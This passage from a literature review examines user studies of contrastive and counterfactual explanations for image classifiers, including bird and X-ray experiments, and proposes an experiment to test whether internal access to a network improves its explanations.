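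*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards teaching than earlier work. It uses generated counterfactual pictures to show differences between categories that even experts find hard to put into words. The pictures teach people about the categories themselves, so a learner could do well without understanding any classifier.

The choice of rival probably matters for teaching too. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment with 628 people on a task other than image classification. Explanations improved participants' decision-making skills when the rival was the answer a person was likely to give. The paper argues that the class closest to P in the model may not match how people think about the task. Goyal and colleagues' feedback similarly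 used the learner's mistake as the rival.

Bird watchers may already choose where to look based on which species they are trying to tell apart. In data they call preliminary, Pazzani, Feghahati and colleagues recorded one bird watcher who concentrated on the wing to distinguish two species of towhee, but on the bill and the area around the eye to distinguish two species of grebe.

### Predicting the network and catching its mistakes

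Ordinary explanations can make mistakes harder to catch. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies of four kinds of visual explanation, with 50 participants in each study. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

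Another task showed participants Grad-CAM maps for four possible species, without their names, and asked which species was correct. Participants chose the right one 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On the wrong predictions, they still identified the species the network had chosen 53.6 per cent of the time. The maps apparently gave participants some information about which species the network had predicted, but almost none about whether that prediction was correct.

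Participants also rated their own understanding of the methods, averaging 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 once they learned how well they had done, so such ratings are a poor substitute for a test of performance. None of the four methods was designed to contrast two classes, so HIVE provides a baseline for contrastive methods but does not test whether they would improve on it.

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether counterfactual pictures help people predict a convolutional network's labels. The network looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The study divided 118 people, nearly all without medical experience, into three groups, which saw counterfactual pictures, LIME's most important segments, or relevance maps. Each person predicted the network's label for 12 X-rays, six of which it had classified correctly and six wrongly. The counterfactual group understood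 the network significantly better and reported more satisfaction and trust.

Participants may have predicted the network's label better with counterfactuals because the direction of change revealed it. They moved a slider that turned the X-ray into its counterfactual, making the lungs cloudier if the network had labelled them healthy and clearer if it had labelled them diseased. The segments and relevance maps did not reveal the label, because they marked only the areas that supported the network's choice, whatever it was. The rise in trust is also a doubtful benefit when the network is wrong about half the pictures. Because the study used only two classes, it could not test the effect of naming a particular alternative class.

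One remedy is to show explanations only during training and then ask for predictions on new pictures without them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, describes such a study, with five training samples and seven test samples. Some people saw heat maps of the classifier, some saw uninformative maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture regardless of the classifier, and some saw no explanation. People who saw the uninformative maps predicted the classifier worse than those who saw no explanation. A study that only compares explanations with each other could miss this harm.

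*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports the most recent test of contrastive evidence, a pilot with 33 participants that used bird photographs. The classifier is a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. It scores each part of the bird from that part alone, and each pair of parts from the two together. The explanation gives each score for P minus the average of that score for the next three classes. Participants picked the true species from four candidates and predicted the model's choice.

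| Method | True species, all trials | True species, model correct | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, Tomczyk and colleagues | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, three from each participant. If so, participants identified the true species three more times with the contrastive explanations than with Grad-CAM, and the model's choice thirteen more times. The paper reports only the difference from PDiscoFormer, another part-based model, as significant. The percentages also suggest that the model was wrong in about half the trials. If so, participants identified the true species in only about three in ten of those trials, whether they saw Grad-CAM or contrastive explanations. The contrastive explanations may therefore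 have helped people predict the model's choice without helping them catch its mistakes. The part-based explanations also came from different classifiers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the contrast from that of the model.

### What recent studies of experts measure

Most tests with medical experts measure something other than whether the explanations help people. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* had seven ophthalmologists and four AI researchers try to pick out the generated counterfactual from three retinal images, which measures realism rather than faithfulness. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three pathologists ticked the tissue features they saw in original and altered images. Their answers can show whether the changes make medical sense, but not whether seeing the changes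 helps doctors catch more of the classifier's errors.

One study of ordinary heat maps gives some reason for caution. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7 per cent), and it rates the X-ray experiment by Mertes and colleagues as the most rigorous. In another of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone and 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction. Adding a gradient-based heat map raised their accuracy to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further improvement.

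*Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) let 24 participants change a bird's attributes and see whether the predicted species changed. This resembles the queries an outsider would make to test an explanation. But the study was exploratory, and its explanations were mock-ups, so participants could not learn anything about how a real network behaved.

### The counterfactuals people make themselves

Mertes and colleagues generated pictures that the network would assign firmly to the other class, because they expected non-experts to find the nearest possible picture harder to understand. Delaney and colleagues provide some support for this choice. They asked people to make counterfactuals for handwritten digits and simple drawings that a network had misclassified, and compared them with the output of several algorithms. One algorithm was designed to find the smallest change, and others, including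 Dhurandhar and colleagues' pertinent negatives, were also designed to keep the picture realistic. People made larger changes than the algorithms did and produced pictures closer to typical examples of the other class.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that the algorithms do not produce the explanations people prefer. Their experiment shows how people write explanations, which may differ from what helps them when they read one. Someone who redraws a misread 4 knows what a 4 should look like but not why the network misread it. A typical 4 may also show more changes than were needed to change the network's classification, as LeapFactual's more typical pictures did.

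### Testing whether internal access helps

None of these studies varied internal access while keeping the form of the explanation the same. Mertes and colleagues came closest, because they tested both LIME, which needs only queries, and relevance propagation, which needs the weights. But they chose not to compare those two groups with each other, and any difference could have come from the display, since LIME's map showed five whole segments and the relevance map was much finer.

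*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) keeps the display fixed. Its participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify time series, using heat maps that overlapped the truly decisive stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. The same approach could isolate the effect of access to an image classifier:

1. Choose one convolutional network and a set of photographs, each with a named rival class. Include as many wrong predictions as correct ones.
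2. Map the margin between P and Q with integrated gradients, which need internal access, and with GEEX, which needs only scores. Use the same baseline, resolution and colours, and highlight the same share of pixels.
3. Make ordinary maps for P alone in both ways, to separate the effect of access from that of naming a rival.
4. Assign people at random to one of these four kinds of map, to uninformative maps or to no maps. Show the maps only during training.
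5. On new photographs without maps, ask people for their own label, for the network's label and for whether the network is wrong. Ask about satisfaction separately.

Mertes and colleagues calculated that they needed 37 people per group to detect the effect they expected. Six such groups would need 222 people, or more if access has a smaller effect than the form of the explanation. The experiment should also vary the number of queries, because participants cannot see how a map was made, so access can affect them only through what the map shows. A GEEX map made with a few hundred queries might mislead people, while one made with a million might help them as much as a map made from the network's own gradients.

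Filter explanations need a different comparison, because querying a network cannot identify its filters. Researchers could show two groups of people explanations in the same format, a few image crops for P and a few for Q. One group's crops would come from the filters that contribute most to the margin, and the other's from the regions that change the margin most when masked. If the experts in Tariq and colleagues' study preferred filters because of what the filters revealed, the first group should be better at predicting which edits to a photograph would change its label.
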